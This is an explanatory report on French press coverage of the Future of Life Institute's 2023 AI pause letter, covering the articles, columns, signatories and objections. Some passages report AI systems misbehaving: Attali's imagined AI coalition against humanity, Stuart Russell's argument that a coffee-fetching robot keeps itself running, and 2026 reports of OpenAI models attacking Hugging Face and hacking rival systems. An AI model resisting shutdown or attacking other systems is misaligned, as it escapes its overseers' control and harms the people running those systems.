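# How the French press covered the Future of Life Institute's AI pause letter, March to April 2023

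## The letter, and French interest in ChatGPT before it appeared

In its open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and became news a week later, when Elon Musk, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and more than a thousand other people had signed it. French readers read about it in news agency dispatches (*dépêches*), which newspapers reprint or adapt, in the papers' own reports, and in *tribunes*, opinion articles by outside contributors. The usual French word for the proposed pause was *moratoire*, a temporary halt that the parties agree on or that a government imposes.

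These systems were large language models, which learn to predict text and can write it on request. "Generative AI" is the broader term for programs that produce text, images or sound on request. The American company OpenAI had opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and in mid-March 2023 it added GPT-4, a stronger model, for paying users.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) fits on two pages. It opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. It then describes the laboratories as caught in a race to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. A footnote supports the word "human-competitive" with two documents about GPT-4: OpenAI's own technical report and a study by Sébastien Bubeck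 and colleagues at Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI. This is narrow evidence from people with a stake in the model, though GPT-4 was about a week old and there was not much else to cite.

The letter then asks whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs (including the fulfilling ones), whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of their civilization. The first two outcomes were plausible effects of the systems of 2023. The last two presuppose something closer to general AI (*IA générale* or *IA forte* in French), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. They also involve what specialists call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over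 the future.

The letter does not answer its four questions, but it says that "unelected tech leaders" should not be the ones to decide them. It proposes that laboratories build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with greater confidence required when the possible effects are larger. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for them. The letter responds that this point has come.

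The letter therefore called on all laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Research in general could continue. The Future of Life Institute added in its answers to critics, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that products already on the market could remain in use.

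The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. That is workable in principle, but FLI did not specify the threshold. The drafters also did not explain how anyone would verify a halt, as Wired's reporters pointed out in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*.

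During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this the drafters wanted a good deal from governments:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of audits and certification
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
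- watermarks and similar marks of origin, to help people tell real material from synthetic
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The Future of Life Institute conceded that nobody could do all this in six months. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The two answers are compatible, but together they make the pause mostly a political device, useful more for building the will to act than for anything the laboratories could finish before it ended. The letter cited human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as precedents, and the institute later added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. The parallel with Asilomar is limited, because those biologists were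 not companies competing for a market.

French readers could also find a slightly different version of the letter in the business daily Les Echos, which published a translation, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*, on 29 March 2023. Some of its wording sounds less like science fiction. "Digital minds" become *systèmes numériques*, "nonhuman minds" become *systèmes non humains*, and OpenAI's statement about artificial general intelligence becomes one about *intelligence artificielle*. Elsewhere the French is stronger than the English. "Confident" of good effects becomes *certitude*, and the outside review that OpenAI thought "may be important" *deviendra essentiel* (will become essential).

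### Who wrote it, and when it came out

FLI was founded in 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier co-founded Skype. Fortune (2023) described it as among the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and since left, so a reader who took the letter for his project would see it as a move against a competitor. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI (Reuters first called it the primary donor, then corrected the story). Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

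The gap between the date on the letter and the date of the news comes from a broken embargo. Before FLI was ready to publish the text widely, someone shared it on social media and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. FLI probably began circulating the text for signature on 22 March. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an early public post about it on the effective altruism movement's forum, is time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March. If that is universal time, as it seems to be, it was six in the morning in Paris and still the evening of 28 March in California, which would explain why both dates are in circulation.

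An early draft of the letter also circulated. It wrongly described GPT-5 as already in training, and Wired quoted that line in its first report. OpenAI replied that it was not training GPT-5, and the phrase does not appear in the final text.

Fortune's first report, published early on 29 March, New York time, gave over 1,100 signatures. A day later, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) gave more than 1,200, and by Friday 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800. Some signatories also withdrew, including Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to remove his name a day after signing. The list then grew very fast, reaching 27,565 in a PDF that FLI made on 5 May. FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, but this count is best treated as approximate, because a copy of the same page in Longterm Wiki's *Pause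 Giant AI Experiments* showed 33,705 that February. On either figure, more than four-fifths of the signatures had arrived by early May 2023. The French reports from the first days concern a list of between one and two thousand people.

### ChatGPT in the French press that winter

By then French newspapers had been explaining ChatGPT for months. On 16 January 2023 the popular daily *Aujourd'hui en France*, with a circulation of about 161,000, gave it the front page and the next two pages. Licata Caruso and Berrod (2023), in *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* ("What lies behind ChatGPT"), described a tool that fascinated and worried people equally. Stéphane Roder, who runs an AI consultancy, compared its arrival to that of the car or the computer. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, feared that people would believe whatever it produced and spread false news.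 Lê Nguyên Hoang, who runs a cybersecurity company and a popular science channel, worried about the personal data OpenAI could collect from people using the tool at work. Félix Aimé, a security researcher, expected it to help attackers write faultless phishing e-mails and produce malware faster, but also to save defenders hours of work.

The two reporters also mentioned students cheating and the possibility that AI might draft work for engineers and lawyers. Nobody in the article mentioned a loss of control over AI or extinction. So the paper's readers were already familiar, in some form, with two of the letter's four questions, on propaganda and on jobs, but this article did not raise the other two. The article described Musk as the "fantasque" (whimsical) co-founder of OpenAI.

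A month later, on 16 February, the weekly *Courrier international*, which translates the foreign press, ran a dossier of four articles titled *La folie ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT madness", 2023). Its summary puts the chatbot's users at 100 million and draws on the British *Sunday Times* for the view that ChatGPT writes with style but fools people. One headline is about a race for supremacy between the internet giants. Another quotes the view that people exaggerate both the potential of AI and the fears about it.

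Companies were in fact racing to develop AI. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and Google rushed to release a rival chatbot, Bard. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter became news.

### What researchers found about the press and its journalists

Whether any of this was typical of French coverage depends on framing, meaning what journalists present as the problem, whom they blame and what they suggest should be done. Maxime Crépel, a researcher at the médialab of Sciences Po in Paris, has studied this framing on a large scale. *Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022) counts three waves of public promises and fears about AI, in the early 1960s, the 1990s and the mid-2010s. It treats an open letter of 2015, from the most recent wave, as a milestone in bringing critical debate about AI to the public. FLI had organised that letter too,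 and Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky had signed it. The pause letter therefore used a form that had already worked, and some of the same people signed it.

Crépel (2023) presented two sets of articles in a June talk, *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*. The American and British set contains 29,342 articles published by 47 outlets from 2015 to 2019. A trained classifier marked 7.1 per cent of them as critical. Crépel mapped which terms occurred together and found two clusters of roughly equal size. The "robots" cluster combined killer robots, self-driving cars and superintelligence with risks to humankind, verbs of domination and replacement, and a distant or vague future. The "algorithms" cluster combined facial recognition, chatbots and search engines with risks to particular groups (such as women or black defendants), verbs of filtering and discrimination, and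 the present day.

The robot cluster includes "job losses", "human extinction", "petition" and "Future of Life", while "misinformation" belongs to the algorithm cluster. By that sorting, the letter's question about propaganda is an algorithm question and its other three are robot questions. The first objections came from the algorithm side. Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper on the dangers of language models that the letter cited, told Reuters that the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters while people ignored harms already under way. Tegmark answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved serious attention.

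Crépel's separate French corpus holds 45,608 articles from 281 sources, published from January 2011 to January 2021, with AI or a related term in the headline or opening paragraph. Four people labelled 2,000 of them as neutral, critical or promising, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. The result was 32,447 neutral articles, 8,900 promising and 4,261 critical, or about two promising articles for every critical one.

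The classifier behind that ratio agreed with the human label on 79 per cent of the 200 articles checked, and it did worst on the smallest class. If the results follow the order in which Crépel lists the classes, that class is criticism, and fewer than half of the articles marked critical were critical. But the human labellers marked 48 articles in the same check as promising and 16 as critical, so the classifier's errors probably make the lead of promising articles look smaller than it was. As a baseline, the corpus shows a French press that was mostly neutral about AI and otherwise more hopeful than worried, but it ends nearly two years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether that changed in the winter of 2022.

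*Ressenti et questionnements des journalistes français face au phénomène de l’intelligence artificielle* (Watine, 2024), a study from Université Laval in Quebec, reports on 30 interviews with journalists in six French cities between 17 March and 17 June 2023. Most of the interviewees worked for regional dailies such as *Sud-Ouest* and *Les Dernières Nouvelles d'Alsace*, and three worked for Agence France-Presse (AFP), which supplies many of the dispatches French papers print. None came from *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *Les Echos* or *Le Figaro*. Watine chose people who had written about AI, ran a technology desk or were known among colleagues for their knowledge of the subject, so the group was probably more interested in AI than French journalists in general.

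Even so, interest had often been close to zero before ChatGPT. Twenty-five of the 30 told him AI had been unavoidable since November 2022. Nine were enthusiasts, 16 were cautious and five rejected the technology. All 30 worried about the ethical and legal questions it raised for the press, and none wanted to leave AI companies without limits.

Watine's ninth question was about the letter, which he called "l'appel des 1 000 experts". More than half of the journalists were sceptical of pauses. One did not believe in moratoria and wanted prohibitions and binding constraints. Another thought that pauses were useless and that the real issue was who profits from AI. A third called the people behind such appeals *pompiers-pyromanes*, firefighters who start fires, because they spend millions developing something and then warn that it must not go too far. The charge fits some signatories, such as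 Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, much better than it fits the professors who fill most of FLI's list of prominent names. But Watine also saw the letter as the industry's own, since he attributed the wish for a pause to the "principaux promoteurs de l'IA", AI's main promoters.

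## How French newspapers and technology sites reported the letter

French-speaking newsrooms received the letter from more than one source early on Wednesday 29 March 2023. Mila (2023), the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, sent a press release in French at 00:01 local time (06:01 in Paris). The release put Bengio's name first and invited journalists to a question-and-answer session.

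### AFP's report and a phrase for the headlines

AFP's report from Paris led with Musk instead. The English version, as it appears in Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023), begins with "Billionaire mogul Elon Musk and a range of experts" and first mentions the letter in the second sentence. A fuller copy, Daily Sabah's *Risk to society* (2023), also names Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and gives Emad Mostaque of Stability AI as an example of an OpenAI competitor who had signed. Gary Marcus of New York University represents the worried researchers, with his long-standing argument that chatbots are great liars and could spread disinformation on a huge scale. The author Cory Doctorow represents the sceptics. He had compared the AI industry to a "pump and dump" scheme, in which promoters talk up a share to sell it. The report mentions neither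 Bengio nor anyone working in France. AFP also remarked, fairly, that the letter did not detail the dangers of GPT-4.

French-language headlines changed the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" to *des risques majeurs pour l'humanité* (major risks for humanity), omitting society. Les Echos used the phrase in the headline of its news report, which the philosopher Gaspard Koenig linked to in a later column for the paper. Pierre-François Lovens (2023) also used it in *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité*, for the Belgian daily La Libre. The wording probably came from AFP's French dispatch, since two papers are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

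AFP's French text was probably longer and darker in tone than the English one. Curto News' *Why Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for Pause on AI Development*, a translated article that credits AFP, includes several things that the English report lacks. In it, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, admits to being somewhat afraid that people will use his company's product for disinformation or cyberattacks. It also includes the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and the loss of control, and its warning of disruption to democracy. Lovens has that warning too, in nearly the same arrangement.

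### The newspapers and the technology sites

Les Echos covered the letter several times within about a week. Besides the news report, it ran an article whose headline called the text a *lettre ouverte choc* that warns humanity of the danger of AI. That headline probably belonged to the paper's French translation of the letter. If so, Les Echos used its strongest wording in the headline of a translation that was milder in places than the English.

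The example of a business daily does not show how Le Monde, Libération and Le Figaro framed the letter in its first days. A month later, on 28 April, Le Monde published an interview with a prominent opponent, Yann LeCun of Meta, under a headline likening the wish to slow AI research to a new obscurantism. *ChatGPT* (Antsiforova, Azzam and colleagues, 2024), a study of the controversy by engineering students at Mines Paris, cites the interview. It also cites a Le Monde headline from the other side of the debate, published in December 2014, in which Stephen Hawking warned that AI could put an end to humanity.

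The technology and science sites were quicker and less careful. PaperGeek reported that Musk had "joined with" researchers and published a letter through FLI, but FLI's staff wrote it and Musk signed it. PaperGeek named Wozniak, Jaan Tallinn and the American politician Andrew Yang among the signatories, quoted nobody who objected, and predicted that the letter would have little effect because even Google had just entered the race with Bard. It cited Business AM, a Belgian business site, as its source, and its French reads like a translation. It calls the training of AI systems *formation*, the word for training people, where Mila's release uses the usual *entraînement*. PaperGeek also used the literal "risques profonds pour la société et l'humanité", so it was probably not working from AFP's French text.

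Futura, a popular science site, covered the letter in a podcast when it had nearly 1,400 signatories, which dates the count to about 30 or 31 March. The presenter expressed surprise that Musk had signed, describing him as a co-founder of OpenAI and a current member of its board. He had already left the board, and AFP had described his time there in the past tense. The error changes his apparent motive, because a current board member would be making a sacrifice by asking his own company to stop, while a former one may be attacking a competitor. Futura also reported that a fifth version of ChatGPT was due at the end of the year and that, according to OpenAI, nobody would be able to tell it from a human being. This is inconsistent with OpenAI's denial that GPT-5 was in training.

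Some coverage also made the pause sound broader than it was, which was less obvious than these errors but probably did more damage. The letter proposed pausing training runs above GPT-4, not AI research in general. In PaperGeek's subheading, however, Musk demands that research stop immediately, and Lovens wrote of a moratorium on research into AI more powerful than "ChatGPT-4". *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !* (Peggy Noonan, 2023), a Wall Street Journal column that Courrier international translated for its issue of 6 April, comes with a summary that drops even that limit and describes a pause on "les recherches en IA". A reader of these versions could reasonably conclude that the proposal threatened work on new medicines, and at least one French-language critic argued that it did.

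### Two columnists in Les Echos

On 31 March Les Echos published *Chat GPT 25* (2023), a column by Jacques Attali, an essayist and former adviser to President François Mitterrand. The title refers to an imaginary twenty-fifth version of the software. Attali had asked GPT-4 for the world's three main problems and three main advances in 2050. The answer began with an apology for being unable to predict the future, then listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime as the problems, and space, health and the control of greenhouse gases as the advances.

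Attali then describes increasingly serious dangers. Students already use the tool for essays, and he says it will soon replace lawyers, translators, accountants and journalists. Citing unnamed recent studies, he puts the figure at a quarter of jobs in the United States and Europe. He predicts that later versions will write novels, as well as software that writes better software. The programs will then act on their own initiative, at first by sending e-mails in a leader's style to give orders or announce embargoes. In the last stage, several AIs form a coalition against humanity. Attali calls all these dangers real and closer than people think.

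Attali's warning fully matches the letter's, and the standfirst pairs "society" with "humanity" as the letter does, but he never mentions the letter or a pause. He wants a world charter that would forbid AI to harm its human makers, modelled on the rules Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots in 1942. He adds that the world will not adopt one unless it finally accepts a global rule of law, just as it has not effectively adopted one for taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering.

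Attali's argument is weakest where it moves from current systems, which he concedes are neither creative nor truly useful, to a coalition of machines. He bases that step mostly on the claim that machines learn continuously from everything they do. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 before releasing it, and a conversation with a user did not change the model. Asimov is also an odd authority for the remedy, since many of his stories are about how such rules go wrong.

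Koenig's column followed within days, after Italy had blocked ChatGPT, and starts from the letter. He holds that the petitioners mainly fear a general AI with some form of consciousness, which would break free of its creators and eventually destroy all life. He traces the idea to Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom and calls both astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios, though Bostrom is an Oxford philosopher, known for his book on superintelligence. Koenig counters with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argues that human thought depends on the body and its constant work of keeping itself in balance. On this view, people can give meaning to things and make decisions because they are flesh and blood. Koenig concludes that a superintelligence without a body would have no purposes and so could want neither good nor evil.

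Damasio may be right about human minds, but his objection answers an argument the letter does not make. The letter never mentions consciousness, and the usual argument that people could lose control of AI does not require a machine with desires of its own. Antsiforova and colleagues quote the version by Stuart Russell, who helped FLI with the text: a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do it if it is dead, so the order a person gave it is reason enough to keep itself running.

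Koenig is more persuasive about the danger he sees instead, which is to people's relation to truth. ChatGPT can supply sources when a user asks, but these are probable sources, not the actual ones, because nobody can retrace how the system reached its answer. Citing Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, he says such systems accumulate ambiguities, whereas science accumulates established results. When he asked ChatGPT who Gaspard Koenig was, the answer was not entirely false but constantly approximate, which made it hard to denounce. Because many users never ask where a well-turned sentence comes from, he sees a "cognitive nuclear bomb", and he expects generated images to make things worse.

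Koenig goes too far in calling the results impossible to refute, since he had just checked one against his own life. But the problem was real and already present, and Attali had missed it, although he did remark that people could pass off a generated text as a lost work by a famous author. Koenig presents this worry as a correction to the petitioners without telling his readers that it comes first in the letter's list of questions.

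Although their columns cover different subjects, both men want governments to act fast and expect them to fail because they have no way to coordinate worldwide. The columns would leave a reader more worried, but neither says whether laboratories should stop training larger models for six months.

### Italy's block, and the mood in April

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on Friday 31 March, two days after the letter became news. According to Lovens, the authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms, and that it did not inform the people whose data it took. The authority also cited a leak on 20 March that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, and OpenAI's lack of any means of checking ages for a service meant for people over 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what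 it was doing about these problems, or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Italian order blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, for reasons unrelated to the race to build stronger systems, and left OpenAI free to train its next model. FLI's proposal would have stopped such training while keeping existing products in use. Commentators still linked the two. Koenig wrote that the Italian authority had seemed to grant the petitioners' wish. He then dismissed its concerns as too modest, arguing that ChatGPT exploits personal data no more than most platforms do and that the same reasoning would justify unplugging the internet.

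Lovens presented the whole week as one story, a "ChatGPT tsunami". It included the Italian decision, the letter, an appeal by some fifty Belgian academics for a stronger European AI law, and the death of a Belgian man in his thirties, which La Libre had revealed on the Tuesday. He had killed himself after six weeks of exchanges with Eliza, a chatbot that ran on a model comparable to OpenAI's. The events fell within four days, so it was understandable for a reporter to group them together on the Friday. But doing so treated a privacy case, a death and a forecast about future systems as evidence for a single danger named after one product.

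In *Moratoire artificiel*, published in the April issue of the monthly review *Esprit*, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) also treated the Italian ban as a continuation of the movement that the letter had begun. He opposed that movement and compared it to the British Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. He argued that people learned to control cars by means other than holding them to walking pace.

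Some of his objections are practical. He argues that nobody could verify that training had not continued in secret, and that a fairly open field would become opaque. Dominant companies have no reason to accept a limit that endangers their position, and rival states will not impose one. People would die if research in medicine or energy stopped. He also questions the letter's logic, asking how six months could be enough to neutralise the threat if it is so serious.

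The point about secrecy is the strongest of these, because the letter described no methods of verification. The claim of openness was already doubtful, however, because OpenAI had published GPT-4's test results but withheld its size and training data. The medical objection works only against a halt to research itself. FLI itself conceded the point about the six-month period. Innerarity ends by valuing the letter as a rhetorical act that drew attention to an urgent problem, and repeats the view of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it is good that the letter exists, "ni plus, ni moins".

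Courrier international shows the change of mood most plainly, because the weekly ran two dossiers on AI ten weeks apart. The first, "La folie ChatGPT", appeared in February. On 6 April the weekly published an article in which Noonan doubted that a six-month pause would be enough, under a headline that means "Let's stop playing with fire!". The second dossier, *Intelligence artificielle, fini de rire* (2023), roughly "no more laughing", appeared on 27 April, with five articles over eight pages. Its summary says that worry has followed fascination, and mentions the call for a moratorium and the bans on ChatGPT in Italy and China. Most of the dossier deals with present-day topics: the safety of personal data, regulation, and the duty of the media to sell truth. Only the last piece, by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, turns to fears of a posthuman future, and he reads the machines' flaws as a sign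 of human weaknesses. Because these articles are translations, the April issues reflect the choices of the weekly's editors in Paris more than what French journalists were writing.

### Did Musk sign in order to catch up?

The suspicion that Musk wanted to slow down his rivals circulated from the first day. AFP reported facts that could support it but did not draw the conclusion. It mentioned that he had been an early investor in OpenAI and had spent years on its board, that Tesla develops AI for its cars, and that he funded FLI. PaperGeek added that he wanted his own model because he found ChatGPT "trop woke".

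An analysis from Paris that Worldcrunch published in English translation openly but gently suggested that some signatories, Musk above all, might be more afraid of losing the race than of AI. The writer's evidence was that Musk had helped to finance OpenAI and then withdrawn, ceding control to Microsoft. This compresses the history a good deal, since Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019, after Musk had left the board. The writer still considered the concerns about jobs, disinformation and autonomous weapons legitimate and saw many good reasons for a pause, but doubted that Silicon Valley's competitors, or the United States and China, would ever agree on one.

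Innerarity wrote of a possible "alliance des perdants" (alliance of losers) that would gain if the race slowed. In the same passage, he suspected that a moratorium would favour the companies that already had large models. Either could be true, but these are accusations against different people, and he did not choose between them. He complained more specifically that Musk had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies.

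Two weeks after the letter, AFP's *Twitter working on AI despite Musk call for global pause* (2023) relayed American reports that Elon Musk was moving ahead with an AI project at Twitter, which he owned, and had bought thousands of powerful processors. Courrier international's dossier of 27 April included an article titled "Le double jeu d'Elon Musk" (Elon Musk's double game). In January 2024, Antsiforova and colleagues listed his new company, xAI, among the young firms building language models.

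Musk therefore had an interest in the pause, since a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while anyone below the ceiling kept training. Whether that was his motive is unclear. Fortune (2023) reported that in June he told the audience at the VivaTech fair in France that he had never thought anyone would actually agree to the pause and had wanted to say it for the record. If this is true, he probably wasn't counting on the six months, but he also had a new AI project by then, which made this a convenient thing to say. The French articles establish little more than Musk's own conflict of interest. It has no bearing on why Bengio or Russell signed, which was easy to forget when an article opened with Musk.

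### The calls to slow down in 2026

French outlets no longer opened with Musk when they reported new calls for a slowdown in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Alexandre Boero's *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA* (2026), on the technology site Clubic, presented it as an alarm from inside the laboratories rather than from the associations or regulators that usually raise one. According to Curto News, however, DeepMind staff and Microsoft engineers had also signed in 2023. Le Monde Informatique's *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course* stressed that the signatories were not asking for an immediate moratorium. They wanted the American government to support international work on ways to moderate the pace of AI when circumstances required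 it. In September Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) described the companies themselves as asking for safeguards. None of the three articles recalls the 2023 letter in its headline or opening lines, although Le Monde Informatique's remark about a moratorium makes most sense to readers who remember it. The larger difference is in the evidence reporters could cite. AFP had noted in 2023 that the letter did not detail GPT-4's dangers, whereas Le Monde Informatique could cite a reported attack by two OpenAI models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and Euronews wrote of models hacking rival systems. Coverage still questioned motives, and one of Boero's section headings warns that the signatories' reasons are not all equally good.

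## Who signed in France, and how researchers and politicians responded

Nearly all of those who signed in France were academics, so the suspicion that signatories wanted to hold back a competitor hardly fits them. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of FLI's list from March 2023, has 1,335 entries, and about twenty name a university, school or research institute in France. The real number was probably higher, since many people near the end of the list gave only a name. The table shows the main researchers among the twenty, with the posts they gave. The CNRS, Inria and INRAE are public research bodies for general science, computing and agriculture respectively.

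| Signatory | Post on the list |
|---|---|
| Joseph Sifakis | Emeritus research director, CNRS; Verimag laboratory, Grenoble |
| Raja Chatila | Professor emeritus of AI, robotics and technology ethics, Sorbonne University |
| Malik Ghallab | Emeritus research director, CNRS |
| Marc Shapiro | Emeritus research director, Inria and Sorbonne University |
| Harry Bernas | Emeritus research director, CNRS |
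| Régis Sabbadin | Research director in AI, INRAE and University of Toulouse |
| Colin de la Higuera | UNESCO chair on open educational resources and AI, Nantes University |
| Fabrice Popineau | Professor, CentraleSupélec and Paris-Saclay University |
| Engelbert Mephu Nguifo | Professor, University of Clermont Auvergne |
| Pierre Boulet | Professor of computer science and a vice-president, University of Lille |
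| Vincent Corruble | Associate professor of computer science, Sorbonne University |
| Anne Jeannin-Girardon | Associate professor of computer science, University of Strasbourg |
| Dominique Boullier | Professor, Sciences Po, Paris |

Sifakis, the most decorated of them, shared the 2007 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, for methods of proving that a system behaves as its designers specified. The letter called for something close to this from AI laboratories, but nobody could do it for a large language model. Lê Nguyên Hoang also signed, as president of an association called Tournesol, without giving a country. In January, he had warned readers of *Aujourd'hui en France* about personal data.

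### False signatures

"About twenty" is a count of entries, and some of them could be false. After pranksters had added false names, the Future of Life Institute said on 31 March that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but that assurance did not cover names further down. The blog's copy also lists Chadi Helwe, a doctoral student at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, twice, gives one Elias Sundqvist exactly the same description as a retired American senator higher up, and still includes Ken Holstein, who withdrew a day after signing.

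Chatila's entry is easier to trust because *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !* (2023), an op-ed he co-signed in Le Point in June, lists essentially the same post for him. By late November he had also co-signed an op-ed in Le Monde with two other signatories of the letter, Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the AI policy organisation The Future Society. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other specialists argued that Europe would weaken its historic position if it gave up on ambitious rules for generative AI. Chatila may thus have cared more about regulation than about the six-month pause, but this op-ed came eight months after the letter and concerned a different decision.

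In *Pourquoi Sciences Po a eu raison d'interdire ChatGPT*, the sociologist Boullier had defended his university's ban on students using the tool. He saw its free launch as a marketing operation that forced the public debate and aimed to get ChatGPT adopted before anyone could question it. The article is not about a pause, but someone with that view would probably have accepted the letter's line about unelected tech leaders.

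### Why Yoshua Bengio signed

The letter's main French-speaking advocate was Bengio, a native of Paris who had built his career in Montreal. Mila, his institute, issued a press release inviting journalists to an hour-long question session at 18:30 Paris time on 29 March. The release described the risks as *graves* (serious) for both society and humanity, whereas French headlines left out "society". It described the purpose of the pause more mildly than the letter did. The letter called for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, while the release spoke of making them more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

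Bengio explained his reasons at more length in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. A machine passes the Turing test if a person who converses with it takes it for another person, and he held that systems such as GPT-4 now passed, though he cited no test results. He would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the unexpected speed of progress and the behaviour of companies after ChatGPT had changed his mind. Competition was pushing companies to drop habits of openness built up over a decade, and the less cautious among them were gaining an advantage. He suspected that many people inside these companies hoped for regulation that would bind everyone equally.

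He put most stress on the political danger that people could use convincing machines to manipulate public opinion, and that the most powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He denied that the letter predicted an autonomous GPT-4 and said such a prediction would be technically wrong. He thought it likely that people would cause harm by using such tools with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. He did not rule out future autonomous systems with harmful goals, but he considered them much harder to predict.

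Bengio's case is more moderate than the letter's. From his explanation alone, a reader would hardly guess that the letter included a question about nonhuman minds replacing humanity. When he discussed whether such fears were science fiction, he pointed to discrimination and to drones that can kill, which are real but are not the fears people were calling science fiction.

Bengio also wrote that signing an open letter on one subject does not mean accepting everything the other signatories have said. He distanced himself from longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future and is influential among people who work on existential risk. He preferred to weigh each risk by its size and probability, and argued that harm to people alive today should not be set aside for distant risks, which are more uncertain. This is a good answer to anyone who judged the letter by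 Musk's name. It does not help much with the objection that the text itself had the wrong priorities, because Bengio had signed that text.

Bengio said there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies. He compared the effort to climate policy, where every step helps even if it comes late, and cited the control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War as proof that states can agree. The nuclear comparison is generous, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968 and several countries have built nuclear weapons since then.

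### The objections in France and the replies

Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor who works on computing and the social sciences, objected to the idea that ChatGPT was close to human intelligence. Alliance VITA, a French association best known for opposing abortion and euthanasia, summarized her interview on the radio station France Inter in *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023). According to that summary, she argued that the model gives incorrect, inconsistent or invented answers and neither references nor authenticates its sources. Koenig credited her with the point about sources in his column for Les Echos.

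Her criticism is an argument against the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", but not against a pause. The drafters wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and FLI's answers to critics mention users misled by chatbots. If millions of people believe an unreliable system, that is, if anything, a reason to develop AI more slowly.

Alliance VITA also counts Chloé Clavel, who works on computing and emotions at Télécom Paris, as a sceptic alongside LeCun. It paraphrases them as seeing no technological revolution and saying that the new element was that the general public could use the technology. FLI replied that the systems were growing more powerful whatever one called them, and that nobody knew their upper limit. Bengio would have disputed that there was no revolution, but he could have accepted the point about public use, since he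 thought ChatGPT's success with the public had set the companies racing.

The association itself was harsher about the letter, calling the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control pure science fiction. It considered a moratorium impossible because developers of all sizes work all over the world, and complained that the letter left out personal data. The complaint about data is fair, but the point about developers misses the scope of the proposal, since FLI said that very few organisations could attempt a training run beyond GPT-4. Alliance VITA also wrongly named Microsoft as one of the first signatories. The list includes several Microsoft employees but not the company.

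It made a better point about FLI's funding, citing the European Union's transparency register to report that €3.5 million of the institute's roughly €4 million in 2021 came from the Musk Foundation. On those figures, the foundation supplied nearly nine-tenths of FLI's money that year, which is more than "a major donor" suggests.

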